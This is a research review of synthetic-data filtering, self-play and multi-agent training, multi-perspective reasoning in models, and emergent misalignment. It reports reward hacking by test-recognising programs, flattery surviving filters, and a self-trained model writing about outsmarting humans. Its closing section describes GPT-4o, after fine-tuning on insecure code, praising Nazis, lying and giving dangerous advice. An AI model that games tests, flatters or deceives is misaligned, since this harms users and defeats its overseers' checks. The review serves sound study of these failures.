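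Feng and colleagues then gave a small model a harder task, calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The model's first choice was within 1 per cent of the correct values for 20 per cent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60 per cent of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19 per cent, so the model often failed to recognise its better answers.

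A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original model that wrote them. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the original when the threshold in the formula reached about 65 per cent, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues describe this threshold as close to the original model's error rate, as the theory predicts. But that error rate is about 80 per cent in their own figures, so the theory only roughly predicts how good a verifier this task needs.

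Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise news articles and compared ways of selecting its summaries for further training. Selecting those that shared the most words with human summaries worked best. A model trained on the top eighth beat one trained on all the human summaries, although the test used the same word-overlap score as the selection. This filter also needs a human summary of every article. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were hardly better than random ones, while Llama 2's own selections led to an improvement. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn. They conclude that a stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier.

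*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear regression, a model that repeatedly trains on data accepted by a verifier moves towards what the verifier believes, even if the verifier is slightly wrong. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's belief is centred on 11, and a model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the model moves to 9, then 10, then 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows towards 1, so the model ends up better than it started but worse than if training had stopped after two rounds.

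In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues started with an image model trained on 500 real images and a verifier trained on 60,000. After 40 rounds of filtered training, the best model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or even got worse, and without a verifier, its images became much worse. The large gain therefore came from knowledge in the verifier's data that the first model lacked.

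### Why strict selection favours easy problems

Yi and colleagues also noticed that their verifier rejected a disproportionate number of images of the digits that were hard for the model to generate. To keep easy digits from being overrepresented in the dataset, they kept the best 10 per cent of images for each digit instead of the best 10 per cent overall.

Even a perfect verifier has a similar effect. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 5 per cent of the time, and makes four attempts at each. Filtering will leave 18 times as many solutions per easy problem as per hard one, and 81 per cent of the hard problems will have none.

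In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset of new, model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. Filtering had left 51.1 per cent of the hardest problems without any new solution. The hardest level supplied only 10.5 per cent of the generated solutions, although it was the largest level in the original collection.

Their remedy is to keep sampling until each problem has enough correct solutions. One version collects 40 for every problem. Another collects a number proportional to how often the model fails the problem, up to 192. Both stop at a maximum number of attempts, since a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time needs about 800 attempts to yield 40 solutions. Models fine-tuned on these datasets scored higher on average across six tests than models fine-tuned on the same number of examples from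 ordinary filtering. Llama 3 8B's score on MATH rose from 21.2 to 46.6 per cent, but that gain reflects the whole training process and not just the sampling rule.

More varied sampling can also help find solutions to hard problems. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) injects random embeddings into a model's input to make its attempts differ more. The researchers took only problems that the model had solved at most once in four tries, collected correct solutions with and without this method, and fine-tuned the model on each set separately. The model fine-tuned on the varied set scored 1.66 percentage points higher, but that set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

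Preference training can reduce variety too. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a form of preference training that preserves more of it. This method produced 17 per cent more distinct solutions than direct preference optimisation on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 10 per cent more on MATH. On difficult problems, settings that favoured variety were less accurate with a single attempt, but with many attempts the method matched the accuracy of direct preference optimisation with 25 to 35 per cent less computation.

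Variety doesn't make up for lower quality, though. Guha and colleagues found that drawing coding questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the best 16 sources. Removing duplicate questions had no consistent effect. Using fewer questions with 16 answers each worked about as well as using many questions with one answer each.

### What correctness leaves out

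A filter for correctness has little effect on traits unrelated to correctness. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and these are right as often as the others. About 5 per cent of the accepted answers will then flatter the user, however strict the filter is. Some traits may not be visible in the text of a correct answer, so checking answers one by one would not remove them.

*EpiCaR* reports that training only on reasoning that reached the right answer often harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This may be because a model that never trains on failed attempts gets no practice at recognising them.

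The effect is most direct when bad behaviour helps an answer to pass. Suppose 5 per cent of generated programs cheat by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. If all of these pass but only half of the rest do, cheating programs make up 9.5 per cent of those accepted for training, nearly double their original share.

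## Can reinforcement learning among agents create new skills?

In reinforcement learning among agents, the agents can create problems themselves, whereas a filter can only choose among answers to existing ones. The oldest way to do this is self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself.

### Why the problems keep getting harder

Suppose a game gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Training compares each result with the model's average result and makes the moves from better-than-average games more likely. If the model wins a share *p* of its games, the difference between a result and the average has a mean size of 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1 when the model wins half its games, but only 0.08 when it wins 98 per cent of them. A player that nearly always wins or loses therefore learns little from a typical game. An opponent that improves at the same rate keeps *p* near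 50 per cent.

The best-known demonstration comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek played by small neural networks rather than language models. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how the hiders at first ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them in place as shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get inside. They later climbed from a ramp onto a box and rode it to the shelter. The players received no reward for touching the objects, yet as many as six strategies appeared in turn, each creating a new problem for the other side to solve.

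Not every game has room for such a sequence. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so every game gives the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. Players can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, where learning to beat the current opponent means losing to an earlier one. Scores can be even whether the players are improving together, have stopped improving or are cycling, so researchers have to test them on something outside the game.

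### Can games teach mathematics?

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trains language models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker played with a three-card deck. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training then uses these rewards to adjust the probability of everything the model wrote.

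A single average for both sides would be misleading, because one side may have an advantage. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60 per cent of games and loses 20 per cent, for an average reward of 0.4. A draw, which has a reward of 0, is then below average for the first player and above average for the second, whose average is −0.4. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate average for each side of each game. Without separate averages, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their average score on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

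The table gives average percentage scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For the imitation column, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
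| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Gains of 10 points from games that contain no mathematics problems are surprising, but much of what the models with large gains learned may be what ordinary fine-tuning also teaches. All three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions or reasoning at length. The other two models have had such training, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

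The scores in the games themselves support the same conclusion. Before training, the base model won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 per cent. The base model probably did worse than chance because it was failing to produce legal moves. After self-play, it won an average of 59.5 per cent of its matches across six games, three of which it had never trained on. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6 per cent.

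Liu and colleagues argue that specific reasoning habits carried over from the games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models considered separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. Similar rates are weak evidence of transfer, because a model that has read a lot of mathematics will work through cases even without training on games. Training on a variety of games made little difference to scores on the reasoning tests. Qwen3-4B scored 43.4 per cent after training on Kuhn poker alone, 1.1 points less than after training on all three games.

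The comparison with fixed opponents is better evidence that a changing opponent helps. Training against random players didn't improve reasoning. When the model trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit this opponent's weaknesses. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on mathematics problems with the same budget, which would show whether games are a good use of that budget.

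### A model that sets its own problems

A model can run out of things to learn from a game with fixed rules. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had one model write problems and solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, the same model has to predict the output, find an input that makes the program give a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples. The computer can check all three kinds of answer, so training needs no answer key. Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

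The solver earns 1 for a right answer. To score a problem, the researchers let the solver try it *n* times. If the solver always fails, the proposer earns nothing, and otherwise it earns the share of attempts that failed. This seems to favour the hardest problems that the solver can ever solve, but chance changes the result. If the solver is right with probability *p*, the proposer's average reward is

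(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt failed. With eight attempts, the reward peaks at 0.65 for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. A problem it solves once in a hundred attempts earns only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail. As the solver improves, old problems lose their value and the proposer has to find harder ones.

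Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained on problems that people had selected. However, the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. The table compares models with the same starting point.

| Starting model | Before | Best with human-selected problems | With its own problems |
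|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Training on self-written problems gave better results in one of three comparisons. The comparisons are rough because the other models are published ones with different training budgets, but they suggest that a model can gain about as much from its own problems as from tens of thousands of human-selected ones. Larger models also gained more, with the 3-billion-parameter coding model improving by 5.7 points and the 14-billion one by 13.2.

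Training the proposer alongside the solver contributed only a small part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 45.4, about four fifths of the full gain. Variety in the problems mattered more. The score fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems as examples to differ from, and to 43.3 when every problem required finding an output.

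The proposer's reward is flawed because it measures how often the solver fails rather than how much it learns. A program that adds a long list of large numbers could earn a good reward just because the solver sometimes makes mistakes. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that their Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing passages, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and call for continued human oversight of such loops.

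### Training agents to work together

Self-play and problem-setting both produce a single model that works alone. Other researchers train agents to work better in a group. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to write an answer, one to criticise it and one to revise it. It is hard to decide which agent deserves credit when the final answer is right.

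*MALT* solves this by sampling several outputs at each stage. With three samples per stage, one question yields three answers, nine criticisms and 27 revisions. The value of a criticism is the share of its revisions that are right, and the value of an answer is the average value of its criticisms. A first answer that leads to six right revisions out of nine scores 0.67 and counts as a good example, even if it was wrong. Each agent then trains on the good examples for its own role, and the second and third agents also train on pairs of good and bad examples. *MALT* is therefore closer to fine-tuning on debate answers than to self-play, because the agents don't produce new data as they improve.

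Motwani and colleagues report relative improvements over a single model of 15.7 per cent on MATH, 7.4 per cent on school word problems and 9.4 per cent on common-sense questions. These figures include the effect of extra computation, because the trained system runs all three agents three times per question and takes a majority vote.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains agents with reinforcement learning as they debate. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is right. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its own answer with the average score of everyone's later answers. Suppose an agent in the second of three rounds gives a wrong answer that scores 0.2 but contains an idea that brings the average score of the group's next answers to 0.9. With equal weights, its reward is 0.55. An answer that scores 0.7 but leads to an average of 0.3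 in the next round earns 0.5.

Park and colleagues argue that agents have to learn this together. For example, suppose two agents can each play safe, with a 60 per cent chance of being right, or explore, with a 40 per cent chance. If both explore, they are certain to be right in the next round. Exploring lowers an agent's chance of being right by 20 percentage points now and raises it by 40 points in the next round if the partner explores too, so it is worthwhile only if the partner explores at least half the time. An agent that trains with a fixed, cautious partner will learn to be cautious. In simulations of longer games, agents that adapted to each other collaborated far more than one that adapted to a fixed partner.

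As a control, the researchers trained Microsoft's language model Phi-3 on either school mathematics (GSM8K) or ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and then tried it on the other. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a majority vote among three agents.

| Test, and whether trained on the other subject | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
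| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI, untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI, trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Untrained agents lost accuracy in the third round, while trained agents kept improving. Training hardly changed the accuracy of models answering alone on the subject they had trained on. On GSM8K, it was 60.4 or 61.1 per cent, compared with 60.9 before training. The training therefore seems to have taught them how to use a discussion, not how to do mathematics. Accuracy in the third round fell by 11.4 points after models were fine-tuned to imitate 1,280 of the best debates, though reinforcement learning used ten times as many examples.

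This is one of the clearest cases of a skill that exists only in a group, but it may not be worth having. The trained debate beats the first-round vote among three answers by only 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on ANLI, and a vote using the same compute as the debate would include at least nine answers. Another fair comparison would be a single model trained with the whole budget and rewarded for answering correctly on its own.

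Companies have also begun to train orchestrators. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one publicly documented industrial case, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi can create new agents, and Moonshot reports up to 100 agents and 1,500 coordinated steps on one task. Because an orchestrator could inflate these numbers by starting agents that do nothing useful, Moonshot uses a measure called Critical-Steps, which is meant to distinguish real parallel progress from padding. Outsiders can't reproduce the training from what the company has published, so it's unclear how much the training adds beyond prompting.

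*SwarmBench* (2026), an independent test, suggests that starting many agents is easier than saving time with them. It measures the average number of agents running at once and the time saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but it didn't save more time than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes such lost time to agents waiting for one another or repeating work.

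### Learning to cooperate with varied opponents

Members of a trained team share a goal. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead studies agents with separate goals, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. Agents that each pursue their own reward usually learn to defect.

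Weis and colleagues trained each agent in games played half against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had its own random probabilities of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of opponent they faced. With each of two learning algorithms, the agents came to cooperate with each other. They defected when the researchers removed the simple programs or revealed the opponent's identity at the start.

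The researchers reproduced the process in stages. An agent that plays many kinds of opponent learns to identify each one during the game and adapt to it. This makes it open to extortion. If it always cooperates and its opponent defects in 30 per cent of rounds, its average payoff is 0.4 and the opponent's is 1.3. It will keep cooperating if the alternative is mutual defection, which yields zero. A second agent trained against it learned to exploit it in roughly this way. When two such extortioners played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforced the change.

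The agents were small recurrent networks that chose between two moves, although VentureBeat presented this as a result about language models. One of the two algorithms was unstable in the staged version, where some pairs returned to defection. The experiment shows that variety among opponents can change which behaviour agents settle on, but not that it creates a new ability, because an agent following a simple fixed rule can also cooperate in this game.

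### New solutions or more frequent ones?

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that training made rare solutions common, or that it gave the model solutions it would never have found. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by comparing models before and after training on automatically checked answers. It used pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. It concludes that the original models could already produce all the reasoning found in the trained ones. For some problems, the original model found a correct solution in its many attempts and the trained model did not.

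Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a model solves easy problems 30 per cent of the time and hard ones 2 per cent. Training raises its success rate on easy problems to 90 per cent but lowers its rate on hard ones to 0.1 per cent, because the model now uses methods that suit easy problems more often. If the two kinds are equally common, the score for one attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model solves nearly all of them, and the trained model solves only 61 per cent.

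The finding concerns a single model that trains on a fixed set of problems, so it doesn't rule out gains from agents that invent their own problems. Lucky guesses can also inflate the original model's score on problems with short answers.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the limit is fixed. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new methods reliable. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher with both one attempt and 256 attempts. The training extended what the models could do, but the teacher supplied what they lacked, so the result is compatible with the view that reinforcement learning alone mostly amplifies what a model can already do.

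In principle, longer training on suitable problems could go further without a teacher. Suppose a solution requires two steps, and the model takes each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts almost always fail. Suppose easier problems then reward the first step by itself until the model takes it half the time. The whole solution now appears once in 2,000 attempts, and 256 attempts succeed 12 per cent of the time. Further training can make the solution common, so for practical purposes the model has gained the ability to combine two steps it could already take.

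A proposer that keeps finding problems of intermediate difficulty could supply those easier problems. The published scores don't show whether this happens, because Zhao and colleagues counted only one answer per problem. A higher score could mean that the trained model solves new problems or that it more often solves problems the original model could already solve occasionally. Telling these apart would require giving the original model hundreds of attempts at the problems that only the trained model solved.

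## Does one reasoning model already work like a group?

Reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes when it works alone. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and this text often includes questions to themselves, objections to what they have just written and fresh starts with another method. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model simulates a discussion among several perspectives, and that this discussion, not just the extra length, improves its reasoning.

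The argument contains three claims: that reasoning text resembles a conversation, that this resemblance causes better answers, and that the model contains distinct perspectives. Any of these could hold without the others. For example, someone doing a crossword may mutter "no, that doesn't fit", which sounds like an argument and helps solve the puzzle, although only one person is involved.

### Finding conversation in the text

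Kim and colleagues collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Four ordinary models answered the same problems, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which share base models with the two reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four behaviours in each text.

| Behaviour | What counts | Example |
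|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | A question that the text goes on to answer | "Why…? Because…" |
| Change of perspective | A move to a different idea, assumption or approach | "Another idea…" |
| Conflict | Disagreement with another perspective, or correction of it | "Wait, that can't be right" |
| Reconciliation | Combining views that conflicted | "Combining these insights…" |

After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, QwQ-32B was 46 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer questions repeatedly. It was also 38 points more likely to change perspective, 29 points more likely to show conflict and 34 points more likely to show reconciliation. DeepSeek-R1 was 19 to 35 points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show questions and answers, changes of perspective and reconciliation. Model size doesn't explain this gap, because the two DeepSeek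 models are equally large. The adjustment for length is less secure, because it assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount to the chance of a behaviour, and reasoning models usually write far more than ordinary ones.

The counts are fairly reliable, since a human rater and a second model broadly agreed with Gemini. But "conversation" may be the wrong name for what they measure. Kim and colleagues also counted verification (checking a result against the target) and backtracking (giving up on one approach and trying another). Anything that counts as backtracking will nearly always count as a change of perspective too, and a single careful reasoner might write "Wait, that can't be right" after a failed check. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to attribute more than 20 per cent of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to the social behaviours, but the definitions overlap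 too much for such a model to separate these cleanly from verification and backtracking.

By contrast, *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same model, QwQ-32B, as ordinarily reasoning in a monologue, and treats its repeated "Wait…" as a sign of wandering attention.

### Amplifying a marker of surprise

To test whether conversation causes better answers, Kim and colleagues intervened in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, each a pattern that tends to occur in certain kinds of text. Out of 32,768 features, they picked one that is active on words such as "Oh!", where a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the contexts in which it was active were conversations. At every token, they changed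 the activity *h* in one layer to

*h* + *s***d**,

where **d** is the feature's pattern and *s* sets how strongly to add it.

The model then played Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, accuracy was 27.1 per cent without the change, 54.8 per cent with *s* = 10 and 23.8 per cent with *s* = −10. All four conversational behaviours became more common at *s* = 10, but the model also made almost six more checks per text.

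The intervention clearly caused the gain, but it may have worked by making the model try more combinations. In one published example, the unchanged model writes a short paragraph and gives a wrong answer that uses numbers not in the puzzle. The changed model tries one combination after another until it finds a correct one. A solver that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, and can recognise a correct answer, will solve 27 per cent of puzzles in three attempts and 52 per cent in seven. The two accuracy figures don't adjust for length, so they can't rule out this explanation.

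A broader test compared 300 randomly chosen conversational features with 300 others. Amplifying the conversational ones gave accuracy 4.2 percentage points higher. This effect is much smaller, but it doesn't depend on one hand-picked feature. However, the researchers required the conversational features to be active near the start of sentences and set no such condition for the others. Some of the difference may therefore come from words that open a new sentence or a new attempt, conversational or not.

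### Rewarding accuracy and training on dialogues

Kim and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown. They based 90 per cent of the reward on correct answers and the rest on correct format, and did not reward conversational behaviour. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflict became more common in the model's reasoning. By step 120 the model was writing "we" and remarks such as "Again no luck". Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

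This shows that a reward for accuracy can favour such writing without anyone asking for it. The writing may not have to be social, though. Countdown rewards any style that involves trying and checking one combination after another, and checking increased along with questions and answers.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 500 examples before reinforcement learning. One version learned from dialogues between two to four invented characters, and the other from monologues that solved the same problems. The table gives approximate accuracy on Countdown, in per cent.

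| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Trained first on dialogues | Trained first on monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

The two Qwen versions eventually reached similar scores, so dialogue sped up that model's learning without raising its final score. The Llama result is more striking, but the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of speakers. In the published samples, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32 and recalculate, whereas the monologue goes straight to the answer and confirms it. The models may have benefited from seeing mistakes corrected. Training on monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would have tested this.

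Initial fine-tuning on Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn faster when reinforcement learning switched to a different task, telling true political headlines from false ones. The comparison model had no initial fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that dialogues transfer better than monologues.

### Are there several voices in the model?

To test the claim about distinct perspectives, Kim and colleagues used Gemini to count the perspectives in each text, attribute each part to one of them, and predict how each would answer a personality questionnaire. Gemini found five in DeepSeek-R1's answer to a chemistry problem: a planner, an expert who recalled similar reactions, a visualiser, a sceptical verifier and a pragmatist who made the final decision. It found seven in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite a sentence, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's text. Across all the problems, the perspectives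 within the reasoning models' texts differed more in traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism than those within the non-reasoning models' texts, but less in conscientiousness.

The five chemistry perspectives closely match things one chemist does while solving a problem. Gemini may have turned each activity into a character because its instructions called for characters. A verifier's criticism will score low on agreeableness, and a passage full of doubt will score high on neuroticism, regardless of who wrote them.

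Kim and colleagues checked Gemini's judgement on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check shows that Gemini can separate real voices without testing whether it would wrongly identify several voices in text by a single author. Running the check on one person's working notes would have been more informative.

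They also looked for perspectives in the 8-billion-parameter model's internal activity. Amplifying the surprise feature activated about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise, after adjusting for length. However, the researchers had assigned 64 per cent of all features to one of these two groups, so almost any more varied text would activate more of them. Evidence for distinct perspectives would be a set of features that is active throughout the supposed verifier's passages and inactive during the planner's, or a way to suppress one of these roles without affecting the other.

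Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. The resemblance to conversation is the best supported of the three claims. The experiments make it plausible that some conversational habits help small models with number puzzles, while the evidence for separate perspectives comes mostly from a judge that was told to look for them.

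### From one model to a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) build a much larger argument on these results. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the original study. The three argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. They expect the next to come from large numbers of people and agents working together, not from a single enormous mind. In their account, an agent facing a hard problem might start an internal discussion, and a participant might start another to handle part of the problem. They urge designers to borrow from a century of research on teams, including work on hierarchy, division of labour and structured disagreement.

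They also state the causal claim more strongly than the study does. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage", referring to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. But the researchers amplified the surprise feature only in the 8-billion-parameter model, and trained only 3-billion-parameter models on dialogues. In the original study, the researchers write more cautiously that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it might be more than a by-product.

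If one reasoning model can produce useful disagreement on its own, a second agent has less to add. Evidence that a model works like a group internally would therefore not by itself be a reason to build larger groups of agents.

### Putting a group's benefits into one model

Several projects have tried to replace a group with a single model. Shu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B reason as a dialogue between characters. When a prompt contained several questions, the original model sometimes jumped between them or answered only the first. The retrained model gave each question its own characters and scene, such as a discussion in a "Quantum Café". The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the prompt contained one question or ten.

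| Test | One question: original | One question: dialogue | Ten questions: original | Ten questions: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.4 | 73.1 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.9 | 63.1 | 45.7 | 52.2 |

Dialogue slightly reduced accuracy on single questions but helped when the model had to keep ten questions separate. This benefit might come from clear boundaries between questions rather than from having several characters. The dialogue version had also received extra training, so comparing it with the original doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue. A user with ten unrelated questions can also ask them one at a time.

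Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converted teams of agents into one agent with a library of skills. Each skill has a short description that helps the agent choose it and instructions for carrying it out. A team that breaks down a problem, solves it and verifies the answer becomes one agent that does all three in a single response. On three tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the single agent used 54 per cent fewer tokens on average and took half the time. Accuracy fell from 94 to 92 per cent on school word problems and rose from 84 to 88 per cent on questions that require combining facts. Both systems scored 100 per cent on programming, but that test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, not whether it worked. Li did not compare the agent with the same model without skills, so the skills themselves may have contributed little.

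The conversion works only if the agents can take turns, share everything they have written and run on the same model, so it excludes debate, agents with private information, and independent samples. A single agent can write five answers in a row, but it will have read the first four when it writes the fifth. This makes the answers less independent, and a vote among them less useful.

Models have more difficulty choosing the right skill from a large library. In Li's tests with artificial skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent of the time from 200. Similarity between skills caused much of the difficulty. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 30 per cent when the 20 consisted of ten pairs of similar ones. Grouping the skills into categories and having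 the agent choose a category first improved accuracy.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, combined roles inside the model instead of in its text. They began by measuring how the model's average internal activity changed when a prompt assigned it each of seven roles, including mathematician, sceptic and doctor. Each change is a list of numbers called a steering vector. A small added network selects a few vectors based on the question and adds a weighted mixture of them to the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. They trained the vectors and the added network but left the model's own weights unchanged. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and medicine.

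| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| Role named in the prompt | 66.6 | 69.8 |
| Combined role vectors | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Debate | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| AgentVerse (the best team) | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The combined vectors roughly matched the teams with about one twentieth of the tokens. But the teams had no task-specific training, so the gain may come more from training than from roles. Prompt tuning, which learns a better prompt without roles, reached 68.0 per cent on Llama, though it made little difference on Qwen. In a test of the method's parts, learning the vectors also helped more than learning which ones to choose, and a trained vector may no longer represent the role it started from. The comparison also omits a majority vote over repeated answers from the ordinary model, which could have answered each question about 20 times with the tokens a typical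 team used.

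## Can data filtering prevent harmful behaviour from emerging?

Zeng and colleagues deliberately gave their model a mixture of characters, but fine-tuning can also change a model's character in ways nobody intended. Developers therefore try to keep harmful examples out of the training data. Two discoveries from 2025 showed how hard this is. Harmful examples in one narrow subject can make a model behave badly in many others, and a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

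### How bad examples spread

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

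According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original experiment's two controls, secure code and insecure code framed as educational, did not have this effect. The second control suggests that the insecure code had this effect because it implied that the model would harm a user who trusted it, not because of the flaws themselves.

The measured size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the published rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions that the original researchers selected after seeing which answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the better estimate.

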